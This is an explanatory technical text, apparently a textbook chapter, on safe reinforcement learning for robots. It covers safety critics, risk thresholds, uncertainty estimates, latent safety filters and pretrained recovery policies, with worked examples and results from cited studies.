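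Thananjeyan and colleagues recommend diverse trajectories that violate the constraints in different ways, but their own scripts achieved this only in part. The navigation script varied the starting position but always headed for the nearest obstacle, so its recordings should contain many approaches and few of the retreats that the recovery policy later has to carry out. The block script added noise only near the red block, and probably seldom recorded the gripper knocking over a different block on its way there. On the physical robot, they drew starting states from the left and right sides of the workspace with equal probability to reduce extrapolation errors, which are wrong predictions about situations unlike those in the training data.

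Shithil and Liu measured how coverage affects the uncertainty that their safety critic outputs along with its risk estimate. In the USB task, the robot could get stuck in a narrow space between two video ports. They collected 200 failures in that space and trained three critics from scratch on 20 of them, three on 100 and three on all 200. They then ran all nine critics on the same 50 new failures from that space. The uncertainty fell consistently as the amount of training data rose.

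So the critic can signal that it was trained on few examples of a known hazard. Since every recording came from one place, the test doesn't show how it would respond to a different kind of hazard. In a separate experiment, the critic caught 82% of the unsafe trajectories when the USB task was set up as in training, but 57% after Shithil and Liu added unfamiliar objects, rearranged the cables and altered the visual layout. The task and the definition of a violation stayed the same. Data for a camera-equipped robot therefore have to cover how the scene may look as well as what may go wrong in it.

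Thananjeyan and colleagues note that the offline data could also include violations from other tasks that the robot performed in the same environment, which would widen its coverage. These logs may contain accidents nobody would have thought to stage, and reusing them requires no new accidents. For example, a recording of a carton that fell while the robot was wiping the shelf is still useful when the robot later has to fetch the milk.

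Balakrishna suggests that when staging many accidents would be too dangerous, it may be easier to collect unsafe behaviour in a simulator, or on a specially instrumented set-up, whose dynamics resemble those of the real environment. His thesis presents MESA, a method that trains a safety critic on violations from several related environments so that it can adapt quickly to the real one. This reduces the number of accidents needed there, but the designer has to judge which environments are similar enough.

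Balakrishna also argues that robots need to keep learning after deployment, partly because offline data may not cover all the behaviour relevant to a new task. The networks of Thananjeyan and colleagues do keep learning, so a type of accident missing from the offline data can enter the training data later, but only after the robot has caused one.

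## Predicting a violation before it happens

The offline data record when a carton fell, but the handover rule needs a warning while the carton is still upright. The safety critic provides this warning by tracing recorded violations back to the actions that led to them.

Thananjeyan and colleagues took their critic from SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), a method from *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020). Srinivasan and colleagues cite an earlier version of the general idea from 2008, when Hans and colleagues proposed learning a "safety function" for an industrial plant, along with a backup policy that returns the plant from a critical state. SQRL predicts violations but has no separate recovery policy.

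### The equation

Starting from state s and action a, the discounted probability of a violation is

Q_risk(s, a) = expected value of c₀ + γ_risk c₁ + γ_risk² c₂ + …

Everything after c₀, the signal for the present state, is γ_risk times the same kind of sum, started one step later. If the attempt continues, the remainder therefore equals γ_risk Q_risk(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and a′ the next action. If the present state is already a violation, the attempt ends and there is no remainder. One formula covers both cases:

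Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ_risk E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

When c is 1, the second term vanishes and the risk is 1. When c is 0, the risk is the expected risk at the next step, multiplied by the discount factor γ_risk. The expectation E averages over randomness in the environment and the policy's possible next actions.

The factor (1 − c) keeps the result a probability. Without it, a carton that stayed on its side would count as a new violation at every step, and with γ_risk at 0.8 the sum would approach 5.

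The recursion lets a label at the end of a recording affect the estimates for earlier steps. A classifier trained directly on the labels would be simpler, but Srinivasan and colleagues point out that it would only estimate whether a single state is a violation.

### Fitting the critic to recordings

The safety critic learns from single transitions, as an ordinary critic does. For each transition, the training program computes the right-hand side of the equation as the target, using the network's own estimate for the next step. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the network's output for (s, a) and the target.

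Suppose a recording shows the gripper pushing a carton, which falls three steps later. If γ_risk is 0.8 and the network starts by predicting zero everywhere, the first round of updates raises the estimate for the fallen carton to 1. The second raises the estimate one step earlier to 0.8, the third raises the one before that to 0.64, and the fourth raises the estimate for the push to 0.51. Real training is less orderly because every update changes the whole network, but the higher estimates still spread backwards from the fall. Thananjeyan and colleagues ran 10,000 updates before the robot began its task, then one more after every time step, each on a batch of 1,000 transitions.

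Because the target contains the network's own output, a wrong estimate can produce a wrong target, which then reinforces the wrong estimate. A target network reduces this problem. It is a second, slowly changing copy of the critic, used only to compute targets. In most of Thananjeyan and colleagues' tasks, the copy moved 0.5% of the way towards the current critic at each update, and in the block tasks only 0.02%.

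They also trained two critics and used the larger of the two risk estimates. If one gives 0.05 for a push and the other 0.4, the program uses 0.4. The recovery policy picks actions with low predicted risk, so it tends to pick ones whose risk a critic has underestimated. Two critics that started from different random weights are less likely to both underestimate the same action's risk. For ordinary action values, where high numbers are good, the cautious choice is the smaller estimate.

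### How early the alarm goes off

Suppose that the agent is heading straight for an obstacle, will hit it in k steps, and nothing intervenes. Every violation signal before the collision is 0, so the sum has a single term:

Q_risk = γ_risk^k

The alarm goes off when the predicted risk exceeds the threshold ε_risk. In the Navigation 1 task, Thananjeyan and colleagues set the discount factor γ_risk to 0.8 and the threshold to 0.3. The predicted risk is 0.26 six steps from the obstacle and 0.33 at five steps, so the alarm gives five steps of warning. In their Maze task, γ_risk is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.15. The risk is 0.125 at three steps and 0.25 at two, so the alarm gives only two steps of warning.

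| Task | γ_risk | Threshold | Alarm goes off from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5 steps |
| Navigation 2 | 0.65 | 0.2 | 3 steps |
| Maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 steps |
| Physical robot with obstacles | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 steps |

The physical robot had as much warning as the agent in Navigation 1, even though its γ_risk was much lower, because its threshold was also lower. The two settings therefore have to be interpreted together. If the threshold were at or above γ_risk, the alarm would never go off, because even an action certain to cause a collision on the next step scores only γ_risk.

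The predicted risk depends on how far away a collision is as well as how likely it is, so a threshold of 0.3 does not mean that the agent accepts a 30% chance of an accident. In Navigation 1, a certain collision five steps away gets about the same score as a 41% chance of a collision on the next step. The warning also comes later when a collision is uncertain. If the agent has only a 50% chance of hitting the obstacle, the predicted risk is half as large at every distance, and the warning comes two steps ahead instead of five.

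Raising γ_risk gives earlier warnings. With the threshold kept at 0.3, the alarm distance grows as follows.

| γ_risk | Alarm goes off from | Risk 1 step away | Risk 10 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 step | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 5 steps | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 11 steps | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 119 steps | 0.99 | 0.90 |

With γ_risk at 0.99, an obstacle ten steps away scores almost as high as one directly ahead, and a prediction error of 0.1 is enough to confuse the two. Thananjeyan and colleagues saw this when they plotted their trained critics on maps of the navigation tasks. Higher values of γ_risk made the risk rise more gradually towards the obstacles. When γ_risk was too high, the high-risk areas spread across the map until safe and unsafe states were hard to tell apart.

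A long horizon makes more sense when each step is short. Shithil and Liu use a γ_risk of 0.99, but their threshold in the USB task is 0.65, so an inevitable failure triggers the alarm about 40 steps ahead. At ten actions per second, that gives about four seconds of warning.

The plots also show why the critic rates actions as well as states. Directly above a wall, it rated moving down as riskier than moving up. A critic that rated only states would give both moves the same score, so it could not reject just the downward one. It could detect the danger only after the agent had reached a dangerous state.

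Designers usually choose both settings by trial and error. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned them for each task to get the best ratio of successes to violations. Trying bad settings on a real fridge would ruin some cartons. Srinivasan and colleagues avoid this kind of damage by tuning during pretraining, in an environment where failures are tolerable. They also showed that the threshold changes an agent's behavior. In one simulation, the shortest way to the goal was a narrow bridge between two lava pits, and random disturbances could push the agent off. The agent crossed the bridge with a threshold of 0.2 but took the long way round with a threshold of 0.05.

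### The recovery policy changes the prediction

The alarm distances above assume that nothing intervenes, but the recovery policy can intervene during online learning. Thananjeyan and colleagues train the critic on the composite policy's behavior, so the next action a′ in the equation may be a recovery action. The critic therefore predicts the risk of taking the proposed action and then continuing with the recovery policy able to intervene.

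Suppose an agent in Navigation 1 is two steps from an obstacle and proposes to move one step closer. If the recovery policy could do nothing from there, the risk of this move would be 0.8² = 0.64, well above the threshold. If the recovery policy can instead turn the agent away nine times out of ten from one step away, the risk falls to a tenth, 0.064, and the agent makes the move. Only the last step, into the obstacle, still has a risk of 0.8.

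If the agent has momentum and cannot stop within one step, the rescue fails and the risk of the earlier move rises back to 0.64. An accurate critic would therefore signal danger at roughly the last point from which the recovery policy can still prevent the collision. The distances in the first table are upper limits, because a collision at least k steps away can contribute at most γ_risk^k to the risk.

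This is useful for a robot that works near fragile things. A good recovery policy lets the gripper touch the carton without setting off the alarm each time. But the prediction then depends on the recovery policy continuing to work. If it gets worse, or an engineer replaces it with a weaker one, the old risk estimates are too low until the critic has learned from some failed recoveries.

The critic can make the opposite error, overestimating risk, when it rates a policy more reckless than the one in control. Srinivasan and colleagues describe this happening when the training data include the random movements of an untrained agent. If a careful nudge was followed by a random swing that toppled the carton, the critic then rates careful nudges as dangerous. To avoid this, they rate a filtered policy that avoids actions above the risk threshold. The filter draws several candidate actions from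 the task policy, discards the risky ones and chooses among the rest. If no candidate passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest predicted risk.

Their implementation only partly follows this principle. Early in training, the critic rejected most actions, including safe ones, so the researchers computed its targets with actions from the unfiltered policy. This tends to make the estimates more pessimistic again. To compensate, they trained the critic on a small store of recent attempts made with the filter active.

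### Predictions in unfamiliar situations

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that filtering keeps the discounted probability of failure below the threshold, but the proof assumes that the critic is exact and that the pretraining data cover every state and action the agent later encounters. They say their experiments do not meet these assumptions, and they leave unfamiliar inputs to future work.

Such inputs are a problem because a neural network outputs a number for any input, even one unlike anything in its training data. A critic trained on upright milk cartons also predicts a risk for a glass bottle, and a prediction of 0.1 looks the same whether the training data included thousands of similar pushes or none.

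Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data rather than from randomness in the environment. If a carton on the edge of a shelf falls half the time it is pushed, and the critic has been trained on hundreds of such pushes, the outcome of the next push is uncertain, but the risk of 0.5 is well established.

An ensemble of critics, each trained from different random initial weights, can estimate epistemic uncertainty. Their predictions are similar where data are plentiful and tend to diverge elsewhere, so the spread serves as a measure of uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread from one network by running it repeatedly, each time with a different random set of units switched off. Shithil and Liu compared their method with an ensemble of five critics and with ten dropout runs per action.

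Their own evidential critic estimates both risk and uncertainty in a single run. It works as follows.

1. Compute the target y from the usual equation, and limit it to between 0.01 and 0.99.
2. Convert y to log-odds, z = ln(y / (1 − y)). This allows the next step to use a normal distribution, which has no upper or lower limit.
3. Treat z as a draw from a normal distribution whose mean and variance are both unknown.
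4. Have the network output four numbers, m, ν, α and β, which describe how plausible each possible mean and variance is.

The number m is the best estimate of the mean, and converting it back from log-odds gives the predicted risk. The number ν acts like a count of the observations that support m. The remaining two describe the variance. The epistemic uncertainty is

β / (ν(α − 1))

Suppose the network outputs m = −1.39, α = 3 and β = 1.8 for a proposed movement in the USB task. The predicted risk is 0.2, below the threshold of 0.65. With ν = 10, the uncertainty is 0.09, which is also below its threshold of 0.45, so the robot carries out the movement. With ν = 1, the uncertainty is 0.9, so the recovery policy takes over even though the predicted risk is the same.

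Training rewards the network for assigning high probability to the observed targets and adds a penalty proportional to |z − m|(2ν + α), which is large when the network outputs strong evidence for a wrong prediction. The penalty applies only to training examples, so nothing forces ν to be small in situations missing from the data. Whether the uncertainty rises in those situations has to be tested by experiment.

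Shithil and Liu tested how well each critic could tell unsafe runs from safe ones. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsafe runs that the critic flagged and the share of safe runs that it did not flag. Guessing gives 0.5. The SQRL-style comparison critic outputs a risk but no uncertainty. In the shifted conditions, the camera views, layout or objects differed from those in training.

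| Task | Conditions | SQRL-style | Dropout | Ensemble | Evidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block stack | Familiar | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Block stack | Shifted | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Nut and peg | Familiar | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Nut and peg | Shifted | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| USB insertion | Familiar | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| USB insertion | Shifted | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

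The evidential critic performed best in every row, but all the critics did worse in shifted conditions. The nut task was hard even in familiar conditions, probably because the robot can fail while grasping, carrying or inserting the nut. The SQRL-style critic did no better than guessing on that task.

The USB results look less favourable when safe and unsafe runs are counted separately. The drop from 82% to 57% in unsafe runs caught left the evidential critic only slightly ahead of the SQRL-style critic, which caught 51%. Most of its advantage came from raising fewer false alarms. It left 91% of safe runs alone, while the SQRL-style critic left 65% alone. Fewer false alarms help a robot learn, but they do not protect the motherboard, and the evidential critic still missed 43% of unsafe runs.

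It is also surprising that the evidential critic raised fewer false alarms in the shifted scenes than in the familiar ones, where it raised none in 86% of safe runs. If unfamiliarity reliably raised the uncertainty above its threshold, false alarms should have become more common. The shift was detectable in the critic's internal features. Shithil and Liu measured how far these lay from their usual values, and the average distance was about 1.2 in familiar runs and more than 8.5 in shifted ones. An alarm based on that distance would have caught the change, but it would also have stopped every safe run in which the only change was a moved cable.

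When Shithil and Liu used only the predicted risk from the evidential critic, its balanced accuracy on the USB task was 0.66 in familiar conditions and 0.59 in shifted ones, about the same as the SQRL-style critic's. The improvement therefore seems to come from using the uncertainty. But the version without uncertainty raised false alarms in 36% of the safe runs in shifted conditions, more than the version with it, and adding a second trigger for the alarm cannot by itself reduce false alarms. The two versions must also have differed in some other way, such as the risk threshold.

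The evidential critic was also the fastest on the USB task, taking 2.6 milliseconds per action, against 4.2 for dropout and 8.2 for the ensemble. All three are fast enough for that robot, which acts every 100 milliseconds. The difference matters more in the simulated block task, where a new action is due every 20 milliseconds and the ensemble takes 7 milliseconds. On the USB task, the evidential critic also flagged unsafe runs earliest, after 26% of the maximum attempt length, compared with 37% for the ensemble. These percentages are measured from the start of the attempt, so they do not show how much warning the robot had before the failure.

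### Treating the unfamiliar as a failure

A safety critic learns risk directly from recorded outcomes. Latent safety filters instead learn to predict what the robot's cameras will show next, then search those predictions for danger. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a version that accounts for uncertainty.

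The filter relies on a world model, a network that compresses the camera images into a short list of numbers z, called the latent state, and predicts the next latent state after a given action. A classifier ℓ(z) is positive for safe states and negative for failures. The value of a state is

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ℓ(z), highest V(z′) that any action can reach}

With γ close to 1, V is approximately the smallest safety margin on the best available path. If the margins along that path are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5, V is about 0.2. A negative value means the robot will fail whatever it does. The safety critic instead estimates how likely a failure is if the composite policy carries on as usual. Before each action, the filter predicts the next state and switches to a fallback policy if that state's value is too low.

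However, the world model can wrongly predict that an unsafe action will be safe. Seo and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated car that had to avoid two areas, one of which no car had entered in the training data. The model predicted that if the car drove into that area, it would jump to a safe place elsewhere on the map. The predicted state looked normal, so checking only whether that state was familiar would not reveal the error.

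They therefore check whether the step from one state to the next is familiar. Several networks each predict the next state as a probability distribution. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of their averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If all the networks predict the same distribution, the two entropies are equal and the measure is zero, however random the outcome is. If each predicts a different narrow range of outcomes, the averaged prediction is much wider than any single one, and the measure is large.

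Any step whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold then counts as a failure in the calculation of V. Since V accounts for future steps, the fallback policy learns to turn away before the robot reaches an unfamiliar situation. In Shithil and Liu's method, uncertainty can trigger a recovery, but the recovery policy gets no reward for returning the robot to familiar situations.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a way of setting limits from held-out data. For each held-out recording, the program computes an uncertainty level that nearly all of the recording's steps stay below. With 99 recordings and a tolerated error rate of 5%, it sorts the 99 levels and takes the 95th smallest as the threshold. The level for a new recording from the same source will then exceed the threshold at most 5% of the time. This calibration needs no examples of unfamiliar failures. It limits how often the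 filter flags familiar situations as unfamiliar, but doesn't guarantee that the filter will detect a new hazard.

In a test where the training data contained no failures, the filter correctly classified 95% of the simulated car's unsafe states. When Seo and colleagues loosened the threshold by 0.3, that share fell to 43%. A detector that used only the predicted state, and not the step leading to it, classified 56% correctly.

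They also tested the filter on a simulated robot that had to pull the middle block out of a stack. They trained the world model on 3,000 recordings and ran each version from 1,000 starting positions.

| Version | Succeeded safely | Failed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Filter with uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% |

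Accounting for uncertainty cut failures by a third, but it raised successes by only four percentage points, because more attempts ran out of time. The filter also overrode the robot 38% of the time instead of 7%. A variant that did not separate ignorance from randomness failed slightly less often, in 18% of attempts, but ran out of time in 28%.

In a hardware test, a person steered a robot arm playing Jenga while the filter corrected risky movements. The world model had learned from 720 recordings, 90 of which showed failures. When Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse, the tower collapsed less often with the filter that accounted for uncertainty than with the one that did not.

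These experiments filtered the actions of a finished policy, a person or a replay, so they do not show how the method would work with a task policy that is still learning. Shithil and Liu doubt that a world model can predict contact between objects accurately enough when recordings of unsafe behavior are scarce, but they did not include this filter in their comparisons. Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no visual distractions appear while it works. The added objects and rearranged cables in the USB test would break that assumption.

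## Pretraining the recovery policy

When the safety critic predicts a high risk, the robot needs a safer action to take instead. This may happen on the first step of online learning, when the task policy is close to random and may push the gripper straight at the carton. A recovery policy that began learning at the same time would also be close to random, so switching to it would not make the robot safer.

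Pretraining can prevent this because backing away from danger is much the same skill in any task, so the robot can learn it before training on a specific one.

### Safe initial performance

The aim of pretraining is safe initial performance. An agent has it if

expected violations in the first n attempts with the pretrained fallback < expected violations in the first n attempts without it

Here n covers only the early part of online learning, and the task policy starts out the same with or without the fallback, which consists of the safety critic and the recovery policy. Suppose a robot without the fallback would tip a carton in 40 of its first 50 attempts, and a robot with it tips a carton in 10. The second robot has safe initial performance, even though a person still has to clean up after 10 of its attempts.

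The definition requires fewer violations early on, but not zero. Shithil and Liu say their method cannot guarantee zero violations either, because the critic and the recovery policy learn from finite data. The definition also does not count accidents staged for the offline data, and it does not cover later training, when the task policy reaches states that the first attempts never did.

The designs discussed here train the recovery policy in four ways.

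| Training method | Input | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on the safety critic | Offline transitions, including violations | Low predicted risk for the next action |
| Planning with a learned model | The same transitions, used also to predict movements | Low total predicted risk over the next several steps |
| TD3+BC | Recoveries steered by people, scored by the safety critic | Low total predicted risk, with actions close to the demonstrated ones |
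| Reinforcement learning in simulation | A simulator and randomised bad starting positions | A reward for surviving and staying near a normal posture |

### Following the critic's slope

The simplest method uses the safety critic as a guide. Thananjeyan and colleagues call this version model-free, because it does not predict how the environment will respond. It follows DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an algorithm in which the policy network outputs one definite action for each state. Training adjusts the weights of the recovery policy π_rec to reduce

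Q_risk(s, π_rec(s))

The critic is a neural network, so the program can calculate how a small change in the action would change the predicted risk.

1. Take a recorded state, such as the gripper touching a carton that has begun to lean.
2. Compute the recovery policy's current action there, say one centimetre to the left.
3. Compute the slope of the predicted risk. Suppose it rises by 0.1 for every extra centimetre to the left.
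4. Adjust the weights so that the policy's action in this state shifts a little to the right.

During pretraining, each batch of offline data updates the critic and then the recovery policy, so the two improve together. Thananjeyan and colleagues trained their task policy with an entropy bonus, which rewards varied movements. They left this bonus out when training the recovery policy because they did not want it to explore widely.

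The weakness of this method is that it requires a better critic than the handover rule does. The handover rule works if the critic correctly predicts whether a risk is above the threshold, but the recovery policy also depends on the critic predicting which of two actions is less risky, and a fairly accurate critic can get that wrong. Suppose that moving left has a true risk of 0.63 and moving right 0.58, and the critic predicts 0.60 and 0.61. Both predictions are within 0.03 of the truth, but the recovery policy learns to move left, the riskier action.

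### Actions that the data do not contain

A more serious problem is that the update takes the state from the recorded data but the action from the recovery policy, so it may evaluate the critic at an action that isn't in the data. If the staged accidents contain only slow pushes, for example, the critic's prediction for jerking the gripper upwards is a guess.

The recovery policy tends to pick actions whose risk the critic has underestimated, and the effect can be large. Suppose ten unrecorded actions each have a 0.5 probability of toppling the carton, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The lowest of the ten predictions is then about 0.19 on average, so a policy that picks the action with the lowest prediction will usually pick one that looks fairly safe but topples the carton half the time.

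The error can then spread to earlier steps through the critic's training targets. With γ_risk at 0.8, an action with a true risk of 0.6 should contribute 0.48 to the risk one step earlier. If the critic rates the action's risk at 0.05, it contributes only 0.04, and the earlier state looks safe too. *Improving TD3-BC* (2022) describes the same process for ordinary rewards, where the dangerous error is an overestimate. The errors compound during training and can make learning collapse.

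Online learning can correct such mistakes, but only after the carton has fallen. Offline training provides no new outcomes to test the critic's estimates against. Taking the larger of two critics' estimates helps when their errors differ, but both may be wrong about an action that neither has data on.

### Planning several steps ahead

The second version that Thananjeyan and colleagues tested checks an action's predicted consequences as well as its score. It first learns a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. All the offline transitions are useful for this, including those that never come near a violation. The recovery policy then has no action network of its own. It searches for a sequence of actions that minimises

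Q_risk(s₀, a₀) + Q_risk(ŝ₁, a₁) + … + Q_risk(ŝ_H, a_H)

where s₀ is the robot's present state and ŝ₁ to ŝ_H are the states that the model predicts. The sum can exceed 1, so it is not a probability, but the planner only uses it to compare sequences.

For tasks where the agent observes coordinates, they used a planning algorithm called PETS. It generates 400 candidate action sequences, keeps the 40 with the lowest totals, and generates 400 more that resemble them. After five rounds, the robot carries out the first action of the best plan, then plans again from wherever it ends up. The horizon H was 5 steps in the open navigation tasks and 15 in the maze and block tasks. For camera images, they compressed each image into a short list of numbers and predicted how those numbers would change.

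A single underestimate has less influence on a plan than on the model-free policy. Suppose the critic wrongly gives 0.05 to the upward jerk, but the model predicts that the carton will then lean further, with risks of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The total is 1.85. A gentle retreat might score 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05, for a total of 0.5. The model-free policy would learn to jerk the gripper, while the planner would choose the retreat.

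This protection depends on the dynamics model, which can also be wrong about movements missing from the data. PETS uses five networks and averages the risk over the paths they predict, so an action tends to look safe only if most of the networks predict a safe outcome. If all five make the same mistake, or if the critic underestimates the risk along the whole path, the planner chooses the wrong action too. The planner also has to evaluate 2,000 candidate sequences for each movement, while the model-free policy runs one network once.

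Both versions did much better than earlier methods in the navigation tasks, but only the planner did in the two block tasks, where the model-free version performed far worse. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning compensates better for errors in the safety critic, but they did not test this hypothesis separately. The hypothesis is plausible for tasks that involve touching objects, since a small change in the gripper's movement can determine whether a block slides or topples.

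The two versions also used different settings. In the basic block task, the planner used a γ_risk of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.35, so a violation that was certain to happen could trigger the alarm six steps ahead. The model-free version used 0.75 and 0.25, which gives four steps. The planner also had two more steps of warning in the moving-arm version of the task. Some of its advantage may therefore come from starting earlier, although a policy that plans may benefit more from an early start. Only the model-free version was run on the physical robot, so the two were not compared on hardware.

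### Staying close to what people did

Thananjeyan and colleagues named better offline training of the recovery policy as future work. Shithil and Liu's design improves this training by keeping the policy close to the recorded actions. It uses TD3+BC, an algorithm that Fujimoto and Gu introduced in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

TD3 is a more stable version of DDPG. *HAD-Gen* (2025), which uses TD3+BC to pretrain simulated drivers, lists its three additions: two critics, less frequent updates of the policy than of the critics, and noise on the actions used in the critics' targets. The noise makes it harder for the policy to exploit a narrow error, such as one exact gripper speed that the critic wrongly favours. But TD3 still estimates poorly the value of actions that the data do not contain. Fujimoto and Gu's remedy was a single behaviour-cloning term, the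 "BC" in the name. In the form given by the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training minimises the average of

−λ Q(s, π(s)) + ‖π(s) − a‖²

where a is the action recorded in state s. The first part favours actions that the critic values highly. The second is the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one, and λ sets the balance between them. Fujimoto and Gu found that this one change was enough to match the best offline algorithms of the time.

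To train a recovery policy this way, Shithil and Liu first give every step of the recorded recoveries a reward equal to minus the safety critic's predicted risk, so nobody has to score the demonstrations by hand. A second critic then learns the discounted sum of these rewards, which is the Q in the formula, using a discount factor of 0.95. The objective is close to the planner's, since both add up predicted risk along a path, but the planner's path comes from a dynamics model rather than from recordings.

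A simple example shows how the cloning term limits the effect of the critic's errors. Suppose an operator backed the gripper away from a leaning carton by one centimetre, and the critic wrongly predicts that every further centimetre lowers the total risk by 0.2, however fast the arm moves. Without the cloning term, the best action is the largest one available, say five centimetres. With the term, the policy chooses the distance x that minimises −0.2λx + (x − 1)², which is 1.1 centimetres for λ = 1 and 2 centimetres for λ = 10. A small λ therefore gives more protection against the critic's errors, but it also limits how far the policy can improve on a clumsy demonstration.

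The cloning term has no direct effect in states nobody recorded. If the carton leans in a direction no operator dealt with, the policy's action depends on how the network generalises. The reward also doesn't depend on how far the robot travels once the risk is low, and Shithil and Liu acknowledge that their recoveries are not optimised to be short or efficient. They used the same fixed recovery policy in all their recovery-based comparisons, so their results don't show how much the cloning term contributed or whether cloning alone would have been enough.

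### Practising recoveries in simulation

A simulator removes the problem of missing actions, since the policy can try them and see what happens. Daneshmand and colleagues trained their recovery policies this way, with no demonstrations or recorded accidents. They turned off the reward terms for running or following a commanded speed. For the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, this left a reward for staying healthy, minus penalties for bad posture, the wrong height and joints far from their normal positions.

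Each training episode began from a randomised bad position and lasted at most 250 steps. For the Go1, the program drew the joint angles from their full range, set the body at a height of 22 to 45 centimetres, tilted it by up to 18 degrees forwards, backwards or sideways, and faced it in a random direction. The policy learned with SAC, including the entropy bonus that Thananjeyan and colleagues avoided, since wide exploration does no harm in a simulator. Training took between 3 and 10 million steps per robot. During task learning, the recovery policy stayed fixed and took its average action instead of sampling one.

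The designer has to guess which bad positions will occur. Daneshmand and colleagues point out that their random starts were all face up, while a task policy that is still learning can also leave the robot face down. The practice attempts also began with almost no speed, whereas in real use the recovery policy may have to take over mid-stride.

Designing the reward takes as much care as choosing the starting positions. The recovery policy for the Ant, another simulated four-legged robot, was clearly weaker than the other two. Daneshmand and colleagues attribute this to a penalty for forceful movements, which limited the policy when it needed to make large corrections. They think the penalty matters more than the length of training but have not confirmed this with a longer run. In a further study on a two-legged robot, the reward that a recovery policy earned in practice did not predict how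 well it worked alongside a task policy that was still learning. A better predictor was how often the recovery policy could save the robot from states in which it would otherwise have fallen.

A recovery policy pretrained in simulation avoids the gaps in offline data, but it has to work despite differences between the simulator and reality. Daneshmand and colleagues' results don't measure the effect of those differences, because the task learning also took place in simulation.

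### Why a recovery is easier to copy than a task

Human demonstrations are more useful for recoveries than for whole tasks partly because recoveries are short. Suppose a cloned policy has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, regardless of what happened before. The probability of completing n steps without an error is 0.99ⁿ:

- a recovery of 10 steps: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%
- a task of 300 steps: 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

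The longer figure is realistic for a whole task, since Shithil and Liu's simulated block task allows 300 steps. Recoveries vary much more in length. In Daneshmand and colleagues' experiments, they took an average of 4.9 steps for the HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, about 20 for the Go1 and 159 for the Ant. With a 1% error rate per step, a 159-step recovery would be error-free only 20% of the time. These policies were trained by reinforcement learning, but the results show that recovery is not always brief.

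The calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. In practice, distribution shift makes another error more likely after the first. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this effect without assuming independence. Let ε be the probability that the clone chooses a different action from the expert in the states that the expert visits. If each step can cost at most 1, the clone's extra cost over H steps is, up to a constant factor, at most

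min(H, εH²)

The square appears because there are H opportunities to make an error, and each error can spoil up to H steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes this as an inability to get back on track after a mistake. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) notes that Ross and Bagnell also showed that this quadratic dependence on H cannot be improved in general for behaviour cloning.

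With ε at 1%, the bound εH² is 1 for a 10-step recovery, where the largest possible cost is 10. For a 300-step task, it is 900, which is more than the largest possible cost of 300, so the bound guarantees nothing. By the simple calculation, a robot that never gets back on track spends an average of about half a step out of 10 in trouble, compared with 206 steps out of 300.

Ross and Bagnell's result also suggests why a recovery policy could help a cloned task policy. If the robot always recovered from an error in five steps and then carried on as before, it would spend about 15 steps recovering in a 300-step task with a 1% error rate.

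Two things reduce the advantage of short recoveries. A robot near failure has less room for error, and a movement that would be harmless in open space may topple the carton. The robot may also need several recoveries in one attempt, especially while the task policy is near random. If each step has a 1% chance of error, five recoveries of 10 steps are all error-free 61% of the time, and twenty are all error-free only 13% of the time. A recovery policy that looks reliable in a single test can therefore still fail often early in training.

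A recovery may also depend on fewer details of the scene than the full task does. *Abstraction-Guided Policy Recovery from Expert Demonstrations* (Ponnambalam, Oliehoek and Spaan, 2021) uses this to learn recoveries from successful demonstrations alone. In its main example, a simulated taxi has to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. If the taxi strays from the demonstrated route, the method ignores the passenger and the destination and uses moves recorded on other trips to plan a way back to a familiar state. If it finds no way back, the taxi asks a person for help.

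In an earlier version of the work, Ponnambalam and colleagues tested this on a 10-by-10 grid. The taxi asked for help in fewer than 10% of episodes, compared with more than 60% for a clone that asked in every unfamiliar state. The method depends on a designer choosing which details to ignore, and a wrong choice could send the taxi into a wall. It also steers the taxi toward familiar states rather than low-risk ones, and the recordings contain no violations from which it could learn what to avoid.

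### What happens without pretraining

Thananjeyan and colleagues measured the value of pretraining by removing parts of their method in the block task. In one test, the safety critic and recovery policy started online learning without pretraining. In another, both were pretrained and then stayed fixed while the task policy learned. Removing pretraining made the results much worse, while removing the online updates did far less damage.

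This fits the purpose of pretraining and gives some support for Shithil and Liu's decision to keep their recovery policy fixed during online learning. But the test removed the pretraining of both networks at once, so it doesn't show whether missing alarms or poor recoveries did more harm. It also covers only the block task, which the offline data suited unusually well. If the data covered a task less well, online updates would probably matter more.

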